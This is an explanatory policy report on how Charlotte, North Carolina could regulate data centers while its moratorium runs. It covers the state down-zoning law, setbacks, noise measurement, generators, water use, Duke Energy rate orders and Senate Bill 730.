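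The difficulty starts when the city attaches requirements. If it dropped hyperscale sites from even one district, owners there would lose a use the zoning had allowed. The city could argue that these owners have no fewer uses than before, because the district used to allow one kind of data center, "telecommunications and data storage facility", and would still allow one, the small kind. Joyce and Lovelady raise this point when they ask whether the law's limit on uses is numeric or substantive. The numeric reading seems weak, since it would let a city shrink any use to almost nothing as long as the number of uses stayed the same.

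Charlotte can't easily treat hyperscale data centers as a use its code never covered, because its current definition is broad enough to include them. Joyce and Lovelady also think that even addressing a new use will likely count as down-zoning.

The new definition would have the most effect on land where the zoning doesn't allow data centers. Owners there need a rezoning, as both of Charlotte's hyperscale campuses did, and the council could expect every hyperscale applicant to meet a published set of conditions. The amount of such land is uncertain because WSOC-TV reported that nine districts allow data centers by right, while other reports give seven or eight.

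### How a setback can rule out a site

A setback is the minimum distance required between a building and a property line or other boundary. Its effect depends on the lot's size and shape and on how many sides border homes. The table shows how many acres would remain buildable on a square lot if the setback applied only along the sides that border homes.

| Setback | 40 acres, homes on one side | 40 acres, homes on all sides | 5 acres, homes on one side | 5 acres, homes on all sides |
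|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 feet | 33.9 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 300 feet | 30.9 | 11.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1,000 feet | 9.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A 1,000-foot setback would rule out any square lot under about 92 acres that is surrounded by homes. Hyperscale developers can buy more land, but edge data centers have to be near their users, often on small lots. A single setback for all data centers could therefore favor the large campuses that residents fear most.

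A new setback does poorly on the same four questions. It amends the zoning text, and it probably reduces density, because the law's "development density" isn't limited to housing and Joyce and Lovelady give a larger setback for solar farms as an example of a possible down-zoning. The owner can also argue that the city has effectively removed the use if a data center no longer fits on the lot. An existing data center too close to the line would become nonconforming.

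Joyce and Lovelady conclude that changes to development standards such as setbacks, parking and design "likely will be" down-zoning. This is a firmer warning than the statute's text alone gives, but it is a prediction by two law professors and does not bind courts. The city could remove one objection, though not the one about density, by applying the setback only to new buildings, an approach the professors call parallel regulation.

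They also ask whether "vertical density" might answer that objection. For example, a 200-foot setback might leave the owner of 40 acres with 19.4 acres to build on, about half. If the city raised the height limit to allow two stories instead of one, the owner could have nearly the same floor area as before. It is unknown whether a judge would accept the trade, and neighbors might not like a taller building any better than a closer one.

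The size of the setback matters to a court as well as to the owner. A 50-foot increase on a 40-acre lot costs the owner little, so few would sue over it. A setback that leaves no room to build is more likely to bring a lawsuit, because the owner has a lot of money at stake. In its National Law Review alert, the law firm advises local governments to stop enforcing rules that are clearly down-zoning, and warns that enforcing doubtful ones may bring claims for damages and attorney fees.

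Two Virginia tools that Central Pines recommends face the same problem. Loudoun County requires a special exception for data centers in most industrial districts, and Prince William County uses an overlay, an extra layer of zoning that marks where they may go. In North Carolina, applying an overlay counts as a zoning map amendment, according to *Planning and Zoning Law Bulletin No. 36* (Joyce, Lovelady and Morris, 2026). Charlotte could use one to allow data centers in more places, but would need the property owners' consent to limit them to fewer.

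### Rules in other places

Several counties have written rules of the kind Charlotte is considering. The first three in the table have adopted theirs.

| Place | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Randolph County, North Carolina | Adopted August 2026 | 60 decibels at the property line or the level before construction, whichever is higher; study of homes and other sensitive places within 1,000 feet |
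| New Castle County, Delaware | Adopted | 1,000 feet from the nearest residential district, unless the developer proves it will meet noise limits |
| Weld County, Colorado | Adopted | 65 decibels at the property line on a scale that counts low sounds, besides the county's ordinary limits |
| York County, South Carolina | Advancing in March 2026 | 200 feet from residential property lines for buildings, 300 feet for ground equipment |
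| Rush County, Indiana | Zoning text dated March 2026 | 60 decibels by day and 45 at night; 200 feet from homes for the lower tier |

Randolph County, northeast of Charlotte, is the most useful model because it works under the same state law. Its commissioners voted unanimously to adopt data center restrictions after a hearing of nearly three hours, according to Randolph Hub's *Randolph County Commissioners Adopt Data Center Restrictions After Packed, Hours-Long Public Hearing* (2026). Many of the more than 30 speakers wanted no data centers at all. The county attorney, Ben Morgan, told them, "You cannot adopt an ordinance that says 'no data centers,'" and said he expected a court to overturn one. He said the board's strategy was to be as restrictive as the law allowed, but he had no formula when a resident asked what wording would achieve that and survive in court.

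Randolph's rules require the applicant to identify the schools, hospitals, churches, parks and homes within 1,000 feet of any outdoor equipment and assess the effects on them. Because this is a study requirement and not a setback, it doesn't take away any land or use, and so it is much safer under the down-zoning law than New Castle's 1,000-foot rule would be.

Another of Randolph's rules looks more vulnerable to the down-zoning law. At the meeting, commissioners required every data center to go through conditional zoning, a rezoning tied to particular conditions, whatever the land's current zoning. The county first put data centers in its code in April 2024, two months before the earliest zoning changes that the law can undo. If that code allowed data centers in some districts with a special use permit, owners there may have lost a permitted use. Joyce and Lovelady leave open whether a special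 use counts as a "permitted use". No developer has applied to build a data center in Randolph, so none has yet had a reason to test the question.

Other North Carolina governments avoided the problem by allowing data centers where they had not been allowed before, since a government that grants a new right can attach any limits it likes. Salisbury did so in June, and its community engagement director told Carolina Public Press (2026) that the result was "a framework", not an open door. Edgecombe County allowed data centers by right in heavy industrial areas with a 60-decibel limit, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written meeting summary, *Edgecombe County OKs UDO change to allow data centers* (2025).

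### A noise limit that covers the hum

Charlotte has the most freedom in regulating noise, because a general noise ordinance should fall outside the down-zoning law. Joyce and colleagues conclude that subdivision ordinances, which the state authorizes separately from zoning, should also fall outside it. The city would do well to keep its new limits in the noise ordinance rather than the UDO, since many local governments have made it harder to tell which rules are zoning by combining rules with different legal foundations in one document.

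However, Joyce and Lovelady advise checking whether a change outside the zoning code is "effectively a zoning amendment". A limit that applied only to data centers and that none of them could meet would look like one.

A new ordinance has to specify how to measure sound. Weld County added a limit in C-weighted decibels (dBC), which barely discount low-frequency sounds, to its limits in the usual A-weighted decibels (dBA). A 63-hertz hum with an actual level of 80 decibels would read about 54 dBA, within a 60 dBA limit, but about 79 dBC, 14 above Weld's limit of 65.

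In a city, the C scale also picks up low-pitched sound from trucks, trains and wind, so a property line beside a highway might exceed 65 dBC before anyone built a data center. Charlotte could deal with this by measuring the site first. Randolph requires a licensed acoustic engineer to do so and to break the sound down by frequency, which would reveal a hum, but its reported limit is a single decibel figure. Dr. Brian Munley, a physician who spoke at the Randolph hearing, complained that sound surveys often leave out low frequencies.

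Randolph's limit also lets a data center in a quiet area make 60 decibels of noise all night, even if the level there used to be 40, because the higher of the two figures applies. Rush County's text lowers the limit to 45 dBA between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. People hear a 10-decibel increase as roughly a doubling of loudness, so 60 decibels sounds nearly three times as loud as 45.

A nighttime noise limit can achieve much of what a setback does. A single cooling unit that measures 70 decibels at 50 feet falls to 60 at about 160 feet and to 45 at about 890 feet. The owner could meet the stricter limit by moving the machine, enclosing it, building a wall or buying a quieter one. The limit also accounts for a site's size without any new definition. A hundred identical machines running together are about 20 decibels louder than one, so a large campus would have to do far more than an edge site to comply.

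New Castle requires data center developers to build at least 1,000 feet from the nearest residential district or prove that the site won't exceed the noise limits, according to WHYY's *‘A modest start’*. Charlotte could require proof of noise compliance without setting a minimum distance.

A general noise ordinance applies to everyone, so a night limit low enough to satisfy people beside a data center might also restrict factories, supermarkets with rooftop refrigeration, or bars. Charlotte could write a limit for machinery that runs continuously, which would cover data centers without singling them out.

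### Generators and air quality

Staff were evaluating a rule that would allow fossil-fuel systems only in emergencies and for testing. The rule would stop developers from running a campus on their own gas or diesel generators while waiting for a grid connection. Randolph has adopted such a rule and caps testing at four hours a month. It also requires a data center to connect to the grid before receiving its final certificate of occupancy. An operator who tests each generator for an hour a month would be well within the cap.

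Rush County allows operators to test generators only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., with 48 hours' notice to adjacent owners. A similar rule wouldn't reduce emissions, but it would prevent testing noise at night and give people with asthma a chance to shut their windows.

Charlotte would have to decide whether to write this as an air quality, zoning or noise rule. An air quality rule may need state or federal authorization, which staff said the city lacks, and a zoning rule may reduce what an owner can do with the land. The city has stronger legal authority over noise, so it could put the testing hours in the noise ordinance, but probably not an outright limit on burning fuel.

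The air quality assessment is legally simpler because it only requires information, but the city can't refuse a by-right project merely because the predictions are bad. The assessment would be most useful to the council in a rezoning, which it can reject, or to the county when it writes the permit.

### Lighting, screening and closing down

Charlotte already caps outdoor lighting and requires shields against glare. Staff were considering stricter limits on light aimed upward, light that crosses the property line, and color temperature, a measure of how blue or yellow a lamp looks. Bluer light scatters more in the air and adds more to the glow over a city.

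Staff attached no down-zoning warning to the lighting limits, but the down-zoning law may still apply. It forbids making any "site element" nonconforming on land outside a residential district, and a lamp post that breaks a new rule might count as a nonconforming site element. The safe course is to apply the limits only to new lights. A total ban on outdoor lighting was on the can't-do list and would also be unsafe.

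The proposal in neighboring York County, South Carolina, shows what stricter screening might involve. The Tega Cay Sun's *York County Council Advances Stricter Data Center Regulations* (2026) reports that the council put data centers in the category that requires the most intensive planting and fencing, alongside salvage yards and heavy manufacturing. The council also called for earth-toned walls with a break in the facade every 150 feet. North Carolina's down-zoning law doesn't apply in York County, but in Charlotte a wider buffer raises the same density question as a setback. Rules on colors and planting within the existing buffer would be easier to defend, though Joyce and Lovelady include design standards in their warning.

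A decommissioning plan sets out what happens to the building and its equipment when a data center closes. Charlotte's staff think the city can require one with each application. The owner may later lack the money or the will to carry out the plan, so Randolph County requires a bond, a letter of credit or an insured escrow account to cover the estimated cost plus 10%. An engineer must review the estimate every five years. The county treats a data center as abandoned after 12 months without operation unless the owner shows that it intends to resume.

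### Notice, outside reviewers and continuing checks

Notice to neighbors is the easiest measure to adopt because it needs no specialist and takes nothing from the owner. A required meeting wouldn't give residents a veto, but the Hood Road meeting in December 2025 led American Tower to change its plan. Some by-right developers might also prefer a small concession to a long fight, although they would have less reason to concede because no council vote would follow.

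Staff said four of the plans and studies under consideration would likely need an outside reviewer. A zoning officer can check a building's height against the code but can't easily judge an acoustic model or a water or energy conservation plan. The August tables don't show who would pay the reviewers. The obvious choice is to charge the applicant, but that would burden a 3 MW project more than a 400 MW one unless the city scaled the fee or the level of review.

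The noise ordinance should come before the noise mitigation plan, because a reviewer needs a set limit to check the plan against. Without one, the reviewer can only offer an opinion, and a city that rejected a by-right project on that basis would be close to requiring a special permit.

Staff told the committee that the city would have to consider "ongoing compliance reporting" and match enforcement to the harm involved. One inspection when a data center opens wouldn't be enough, because operators often fill the building over several years, and it needs less cooling and makes less noise when half empty than when full. The city could ask for a new sound test each time the power load passed a set level, and respond to complaints in between.

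### The timetable since the vote

The only date the city has set for this work is the end of the moratorium. As of October 28, it had not named a consultant or released a schedule of task force meetings. The consultant's work and the task force's depend on each other. A consultant can't write a rule for high-intensity sites until someone decides which sites count as high-intensity, and the task force will find it hard to judge a setback or a decibel limit without seeing the wording.

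Before it has its own draft, Charlotte may be able to borrow from a model ordinance that city and county planners in Durham are developing with the Central Pines Regional Council for their region. Jones wrote in August that staff expected a draft by December 2026, the adoption process to begin in January, and a final vote by May 2027. That would leave Charlotte about five months to see how developers and their lawyers responded. The noise, lighting and decommissioning sections should transfer well, but the zoning sections may not, because Charlotte's rules have to fit the definition it already has.

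## Water, electricity and the state decisions the city is waiting for

Charlotte has far more control over a data center's water than over its electricity. The city owns the water system and can decide what a large customer must show and pay before connecting, but the state utilities commission approves Duke Energy's terms for electric service. The commission approved new terms for the largest data centers on November 16, three weeks after the council extended the moratorium.

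### Charlotte Water's rules

Charlotte Water requires a water impact study from every large user. Utilities generally use these studies to compare a project's highest daily demand with the spare capacity of the pipes, pumps and treatment plants that would serve it. If the project needs more than the spare capacity, the developer pays for the upgrades. In August, city staff told the council's planning committee that the city recovers its capital investment, its operating costs and the cost of treating each gallon. Households should therefore not have to pay for a bigger water main that only a data center needs.

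These charges don't help much in a drought. A developer can pay for a larger pipe but can't put more water in the river.

The city can ask applicants for a water conservation plan, and staff were evaluating whether to ask for regular reports of water use as well. Charlotte Water already meters the water it sells, so the reports would be most useful if operators had to publish them or include water from wells.

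A good conservation plan would distinguish water that the operator reuses from water that evaporates. According to REBIC, older evaporative systems circulate water two to five times, while Apple's data center in Maiden reuses each gallon 37 times before releasing it. More reuse means less wastewater, but removing the same heat by evaporation takes about the same amount of water, so an operator with a high reuse figure could still use up a lot of water.

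The city can't write closed-loop cooling into the plan on its own, because the state building code covers cooling equipment and cities need state approval to add stricter requirements. Charlotte Water might be able to limit the gallons a data center uses as a condition of service, without naming any equipment. The August tables don't include that option. If only one kind of cooling could meet the limit, a developer could argue that the city was regulating equipment.

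### PowerHouse's 1.2 million gallons a day

PowerHouse's summer peak, which city staff compared with the water use of about 4,000 homes, works out to 300 gallons per home.

WFAE's account of the staff briefing doesn't specify whether this would be drinking water or reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater that a utility supplies for uses such as cooling and irrigation. The comparison with homes suggests drinking water but isn't conclusive. Using reclaimed water would leave more drinking water capacity for homes. But the city would otherwise return most of that wastewater to a river, so evaporating it would still reduce the flow downstream.

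The comparison with 4,000 homes probably understates the effect on rivers. Most of the water people use indoors goes down a drain, and the utility treats and releases it, but water that evaporates from a cooling tower doesn't reliably return to the same river.

PowerHouse's peak water use works out to 0.38 liters per kilowatt-hour if the campus draws 500 MW, or 0.63 if it draws 300 MW. REBIC reports that leading designs aim for 0.30 or less. Operators usually calculate this ratio over a whole year, so PowerHouse's annual figure might be closer to that target than its summer peak is.

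### The Catawba Riverkeeper's concerns

The Catawba Riverkeeper Foundation, an environmental group with more than 8,000 members, supported the first pause. Its *Comments on the Charlotte Data Center Moratorium* (Drinkard, 2026) calls net water use the most important measure of a data center's effect on the river. Net use includes water that evaporates at the power plants that supply the center's electricity.

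The group cites the Catawba Nuclear Station on Lake Wylie, which uses about 30 million gallons of water a day to produce 2,300 MW. At that rate, generating electricity for a 400 MW campus such as the one on Moores Chapel Road takes about 5.2 million gallons a day. PowerHouse's electricity would require between 3.9 and 6.5 million gallons a day, at least three times its own peak summer water use.

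These figures are probably too high for Duke's system as a whole, since solar panels and modern gas plants use less water than a nuclear plant. But they help test the objection that closed-loop cooling only moves water use to the power plant. At the nuclear station's rate, generating about 92 MW of extra power would use 1.2 million gallons a day. That much power is 18% to 31% of PowerHouse's expected demand. Closed-loop cooling would save water overall on a hot day unless it needed more than about 92 MW of extra power.

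The Riverkeeper was also worried about planning, because the most accurate forecast of the region's water supply, a 2026 plan by the Catawba-Wateree Water Management Group, leaves out growth in data centers' water use. Reliable figures for that growth are scarce. The Riverkeeper asked that the management group model each large project's direct and indirect water use and that operators report their actual use. It also suggested banning nondisclosure agreements between developers and elected officials. Charlotte could act on reporting and on agreements its own officials sign, but modeling the whole river would require figures from Duke and other communities.

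During a drought, utilities and other large water users on the Catawba follow shared restrictions called the Low Inflow Protocol. The Riverkeeper wants large data centers to have conservation plans that comply with it, and considers it hypocritical to restrict residents while permitting data centers that can't or won't cut back. Complying would be hard for a data center cooled by evaporation, because droughts often coincide with hot weather, when it needs the most water. The requirement would be more useful to the city if it applied from the start, because developers who knew about it before building could choose a different cooling system.

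### How a data center can raise other customers' bills

Duke builds power plants and lines, and the utilities commission lets it recover the cost plus a profit from customers. The commission also decides how much each class of customer pays. If a data center pays less than it costs to serve, households and other businesses make up the difference.

The largest risk is that Duke builds for a customer who uses less power than planned or never arrives. In South Carolina, charges for an abandoned nuclear project still made up 5.6% of Dominion Energy customers' bills in 2024, according to UNC Media Hub's *North Carolina’s data center boom is reshaping the state’s energy environment*. A 2025 North Carolina law, Senate Bill 266, lets utilities add the cost of unfinished plants to their rates every year. Previously they had to show that this was necessary for their financial stability. The commission's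 Public Staff, which represents customers, estimated that the law would shift at least $24.8 million a year in fuel costs from large commercial customers to households.

Duke argues that selling more electricity spreads its fixed costs over more units, which holds down rates. This works if the new customers pay more than it costs to serve them. But at a commission conference in October 2025, Duke's presenters didn't expect that benefit for 15 years. Michael Quinto, a Duke planning director, said "Rates will go up regardless," citing inflation in fuel and operating costs.

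*Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking which costs would not exist "but for" the data center. The cost of a substation that serves one campus is easy to assign to the data center, but the cost of a new power plant is much harder to assign because Duke may also need the plant for homes and factories.

A contract can limit the risk by setting a minimum bill. Suppose Duke spends $100 million a year to serve a campus, and the campus would pay $110 million if it used all the power it had reserved. The table shows how much of the cost would fall on other customers if the campus used less. The figures are invented, and real bills have more parts.

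| Share of reserved power used | Cost left to others, no minimum bill | Cost left to others, 75% minimum bill |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None ($10 million surplus) | None ($10 million surplus) |
| 75% | $17.5 million | $17.5 million |
| 40% | $56 million | $17.5 million |
| 0% | $100 million | $17.5 million |

The minimum bill greatly reduces the loss, but Duke would have to charge a higher rate or set a higher minimum to eliminate it. Contract length matters too, because other customers may still be paying for a power plant decades after a data center's contract ends. Leah Weaver, an engineer with the Public Staff, said at the conference that people not yet born could have to pay for a nuclear plant with a 60-year life.

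### Duke's terms for large customers

By October 2025, Duke required large customers to sign contracts of at least 15 years, make a refundable advance payment for their grid connection and pay damages if they withdrew. The advance payment can equal the full estimated cost of the new infrastructure. REBIC says a developer must also pay a nonrefundable $100,000 for a study. A speculative developer might apply in several states for little money, but keeping several applications active would be expensive.

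Duke told the commission at that conference that it didn't need to completely overhaul how it set rates. The Public Staff disagreed and recommended special rates or contract terms for large customers in the next rate case. Ouzts reported in *Duke Energy proposes special rules for data centers in North Carolina* that Duke proposed a special rate after all in late June 2026. Latitude Media was skeptical of the proposal in *Duke Energy's light touch large load tariff could be a problem*.

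On July 23, Duke also signed a voluntary federal pledge not to make households and small businesses pay for data centers' growing electricity costs. Attorney General Jeff Jackson said that "a promise in Washington doesn't lower a power bill in North Carolina," and he and Governor Josh Stein said the commission should make the pledge binding (McLaughlin, 2026, *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally*).

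The pledge encourages data centers to make their backup generators available when demand on the grid is high, which could conflict with a rule Charlotte is studying. Using the generators this way could reduce the need for new power plants, but neighbors would breathe more diesel exhaust, probably on the hottest and coldest days. If the city limits fossil-fuel generators to emergencies and testing, it will have to specify whether a grid shortage counts as an emergency.

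Duke reached an agreement on a special rate by October 7, according to Turner (2026) in *Duke Energy reaches agreement on new, special rates for large users*. The commission's orders of November 16 then created a separate rate schedule for data centers that use more than 100 MW. These data centers must sign contracts of at least 15 years and have a minimum billing demand of 75%, according to secwatch.observer's *NCUC approves Duke Energy Carolinas and Progress rate settlements with 9.8% ROE* (2026), an automated summary of Duke's filing with federal securities regulators. The minimum means they pay for at least three-quarters of the power they have reserved, even if they use less.

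Duke had described the same 15-year term a year earlier, but the commission has now put it in a rate schedule, which Duke can't waive for a favored customer without permission. Both of Charlotte's hyperscale campuses are large enough for the schedule to apply, though contracts they signed earlier might exempt them. The Hood Road and Uptown projects are far too small to be covered.

The same orders raised rates for all customers starting January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026) reports an average increase of 3.7% a year for two years at Duke Energy Carolinas, the subsidiary that serves Charlotte. *Duke Energy rates are going up next year* (Turner, 2026) applies that figure to residential customers, but it appears to be the average for all customer classes. Households will pay 4.7% more each year, or about $6 to $10 a month, according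 to Focal News' *Duke Energy Rate Hike Approved by NC Utilities Commission* (2026). Over two years, that is close to the 9.5% increase that Jackson's office calculated from the proposed settlement in July.

Existing data centers can explain little of this increase, since they account for less than 1% of Duke's peak demand. Spending to prepare for new ones may explain more.

### Duke's forecast and the new power plants

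Duke's October 2025 plan forecasts that annual electricity use in the Carolinas will grow by 80 terawatt-hours over 15 years, after growing by about 10 in the previous 15. Data centers account for more than 85% of the forecast increase, according to UNC Media Hub. A 400 MW campus running at full power all year would use 3.5 terawatt-hours, so the data center share is equivalent to at least 19 such campuses. PowerHouse and Moores Chapel Road together could account for about a tenth of the total growth.

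Duke's forecast of demand growth is very uncertain. The North Carolina Energy Policy Task Force's *Interim Report* (2026) gives Duke's range for total growth over 15 years as 16% to 60%. Utility Dive reported in 2025 that Duke's estimate of large new loads by 2035 had risen by nearly 2,000 MW in one year, to 5,900 MW. Customers could pay for plants they don't need if Duke plans for too much growth, and the grid could run short of power if it plans for too little.

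On November 16 the North Carolina Utilities Commission (2026) also approved Duke's next steps for meeting demand. Duke will pursue about 3,840 MW of new gas generation between 2030 and 2033, up to 2,300 MW of solar and up to 2,700 MW of additional battery storage. It can keep some coal units open longer than the commission had planned in 2024. Duke must submit its next plan in the fall of 2027, about when Charlotte's moratorium ends.

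Data centers could reduce the need for new power plants by briefly using less electricity. UNC Media Hub cites a Duke University study which found that curtailing large customers by 0.5% could free up nearly 100,000 MW nationwide. An operator could move some work to another hour or another city, which is easier for training an AI model than for running a hospital's records.

Charlotte has little say in this. Staff thought the city could require an energy conservation plan with each application, and it already offers a bonus to developers who earn green building certification. In a rezoning, the council could ask a developer to commit to using less power at peak times. For a by-right project, which needs no rezoning, the city would have to rely on Duke's terms.

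### Senate Bill 730

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), Senate Bill 730, covers data centers with a peak demand of 100 MW or more but excludes computing that only supports another business. Representative Dean Arp, a Republican from neighboring Union County who helped write the bill, told reporters that lawmakers were "being proactive to protect the ratepayers", according to WHQR's *NC bill proposes data center regulations* (2026).

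The House approved the bill 69 to 44 on its second reading on June 3 (Bae, 2026, *NC bill would require data centers to pay for grid upgrades*). *NC House passes data center regulation, pro-nuclear power bill* (Wagner, 2026) reported its passage the next day. Because the House had rewritten a Senate bill, the Senate had to agree to the changes. On August 3, city staff still listed the bill as proposed. On October 26, the council was still waiting to learn what regulations the state would adopt.

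A city would have to require a noise study before approving a rezoning or building permit for a new data center of this size. The study would have to cover homes and schools within 500 feet of the property line, and the city could expand it to include water, air quality, heat, parks and other effects. By-right projects would also need the study because they need building permits.

City staff already think Charlotte can ask for a noise plan and an air quality assessment. The bill would give those requests a firmer legal basis, because the state would impose the requirement, and would add heat to the subjects a study can cover. But the city could use the results only to check a project against its existing plans, ordinances and other laws, so Charlotte would still need a better noise limit.

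The bill would regulate cooling at the largest data centers, which Charlotte can't do directly. The developer would have to attest that the data center will use a closed-loop or liquid cooling system that minimizes water use, and the state Department of Environmental Quality would write rules banning cooling that relies mainly on evaporation. Charlotte would still need an indirect way to influence cooling at smaller data centers.

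The ban probably wouldn't apply to PowerHouse. The department's rules would cover only data centers that had no local development approvals or state permits when the rules took effect, and the council approved PowerHouse's site plan in 2023. Moores Chapel Road would be exempt for the same reason. So the bill could prevent another project with as much water demand as PowerHouse, but it wouldn't reduce PowerHouse's demand.

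The bill requires contract terms "designed to" protect other customers, and those terms must prevent subsidies "to the maximum extent reasonably feasible". This is weaker than Bae's description of the bill as requiring developers to pay for the grid upgrades and generation they need. Contracts would need to include a minimum bill, financial guarantees and termination terms, and to last long enough for the utility to recover its added costs.

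The November orders already achieve part of this through the 15-year term and the 75% minimum. The bill could require longer contracts where 15 years isn't enough. It would also make Duke file every contract with the commission and report how much power each data center reserved and how much it used. The companies could keep parts of the contracts confidential, but the demand reports would still help show whether Duke was building for customers who didn't need the power.

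Other provisions would bar local governments from offering economic incentives to data centers of this size and prohibit anyone from using eminent domain to take land for them. Charlotte would lose one way to compete for a project, but it wouldn't have to match subsidies from nearby counties. The bill also calls for an outside study, due by May 1, 2027, of how to protect other customers from the cost of large loads. If the study were on time, Charlotte would have more than five months to read it before the moratorium ended.

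Critics quoted in Inside Climate News' *A New N.C. Ratepayer Bill Puts the Brakes on Data Centers* think the bill is too weak. One critic, Roberson, wants it to cover data centers of 50 MW or more and noise up to a mile away, and said a 50 MW data center near a family cabin "drove people crazy". Amy Adams, who worked at the state environmental department for a decade, objected that closed-loop systems still need flushing. Because the bill's threshold is 100 MW, a developer could also plan a 95 MW campus in Charlotte and avoid all of these requirements.

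The bill's energy provisions may be harder to pass. Under the bill, the commission couldn't allow Duke to retire a large coal or gas plant until it had approved a nuclear plant of at least 1,000 MW. Wagner reports concern that this would prolong coal use. The commission is still considering two nuclear options, and the smaller one, at 600 MW, wouldn't meet that minimum. A lawmaker who supports data center rules might therefore vote against the bill.

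### The sales tax exemption

North Carolina exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on electricity and related equipment. LaWana Mayfield complained in May that state incentives for "certain companies" were straining the city's resources, WFAE reported. The state budget for fiscal year 2027 would end the exemption for electricity, according to the city's August presentation, which doesn't specify whether the budget had become law. Skibell (2026) wrote in *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax* on July 2 that lawmakers expected to send the budget to Governor Stein soon. The deal only partly met Stein's request to end all the tax breaks.

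The tax would apply to electricity that new and existing data centers buy after the budget becomes law. It would cover the projects that Charlotte's moratorium exempts, including PowerHouse. A 400 MW campus running at full power, paying an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and a 7% tax, would owe about $17 million a year. The tax alone probably would not stop a company that has already committed billions of dollars.

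The change would give Charlotte no new power over land, noise or water. It might make some city incentives harder to justify, because the city would be giving back part of what the state had decided to collect.

### A statewide moratorium and the down-zoning law

In October 2026, four groups, including the Piedmont Environmental Alliance and Yadkin Riverkeeper, demanded a two-year state moratorium on hyperscale data centers (Moody, 2026, *Environmental, political advocates call for data center moratorium in NC*). WSOC-TV reported on October 26 that the proposal had support from both parties.

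A statewide moratorium would weaken one of the best arguments against Charlotte's moratorium, which is that developers will build elsewhere on Duke's grid and pay property tax there. They could still build in South Carolina, where Duke Energy Carolinas also operates.

If the state paused only hyperscale projects, Charlotte could let its moratorium end for small data centers and still have time to finish the rules for large ones. A two-year state pause starting in early 2027 would last more than a year beyond the city's moratorium. Its effect on PowerHouse and Moores Chapel Road would depend on the exemptions. Stopping construction that a city had already approved would probably bring lawsuits.

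Changing the 2024 down-zoning law would help Charlotte more than any other proposal. If the legislature passed the repeal bill, the council could again remove data centers from a zoning district without each owner's consent. It could also require a rezoning for every hyperscale campus or set a deep setback from homes. Lawmakers worried about property rights could instead exempt only data center rules from the ban, which would give Charlotte nearly everything it needs on this issue while preserving other owners' protections.

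Senate Bill 730 wouldn't let Charlotte remove hyperscale campuses from the districts that now allow them. Its site assessment section preserves "existing local zoning authority", which means authority as limited by the 2024 law. The city could therefore get a state ban on evaporative cooling and still lack this zoning power.

The legislative calendar adds to the uncertainty. The legislature elected in November 2026 convenes in January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. City staff have suggested making data center regulation a priority on Charlotte's legislative agenda, its list of requests to state lawmakers. The council could also ask its consultant to draft two sets of zoning rules, one under current law and one in case the legislature gives the city more authority. If lawmakers acted in the summer of 2027, the city would have a draft ready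 for a hearing before October 18.
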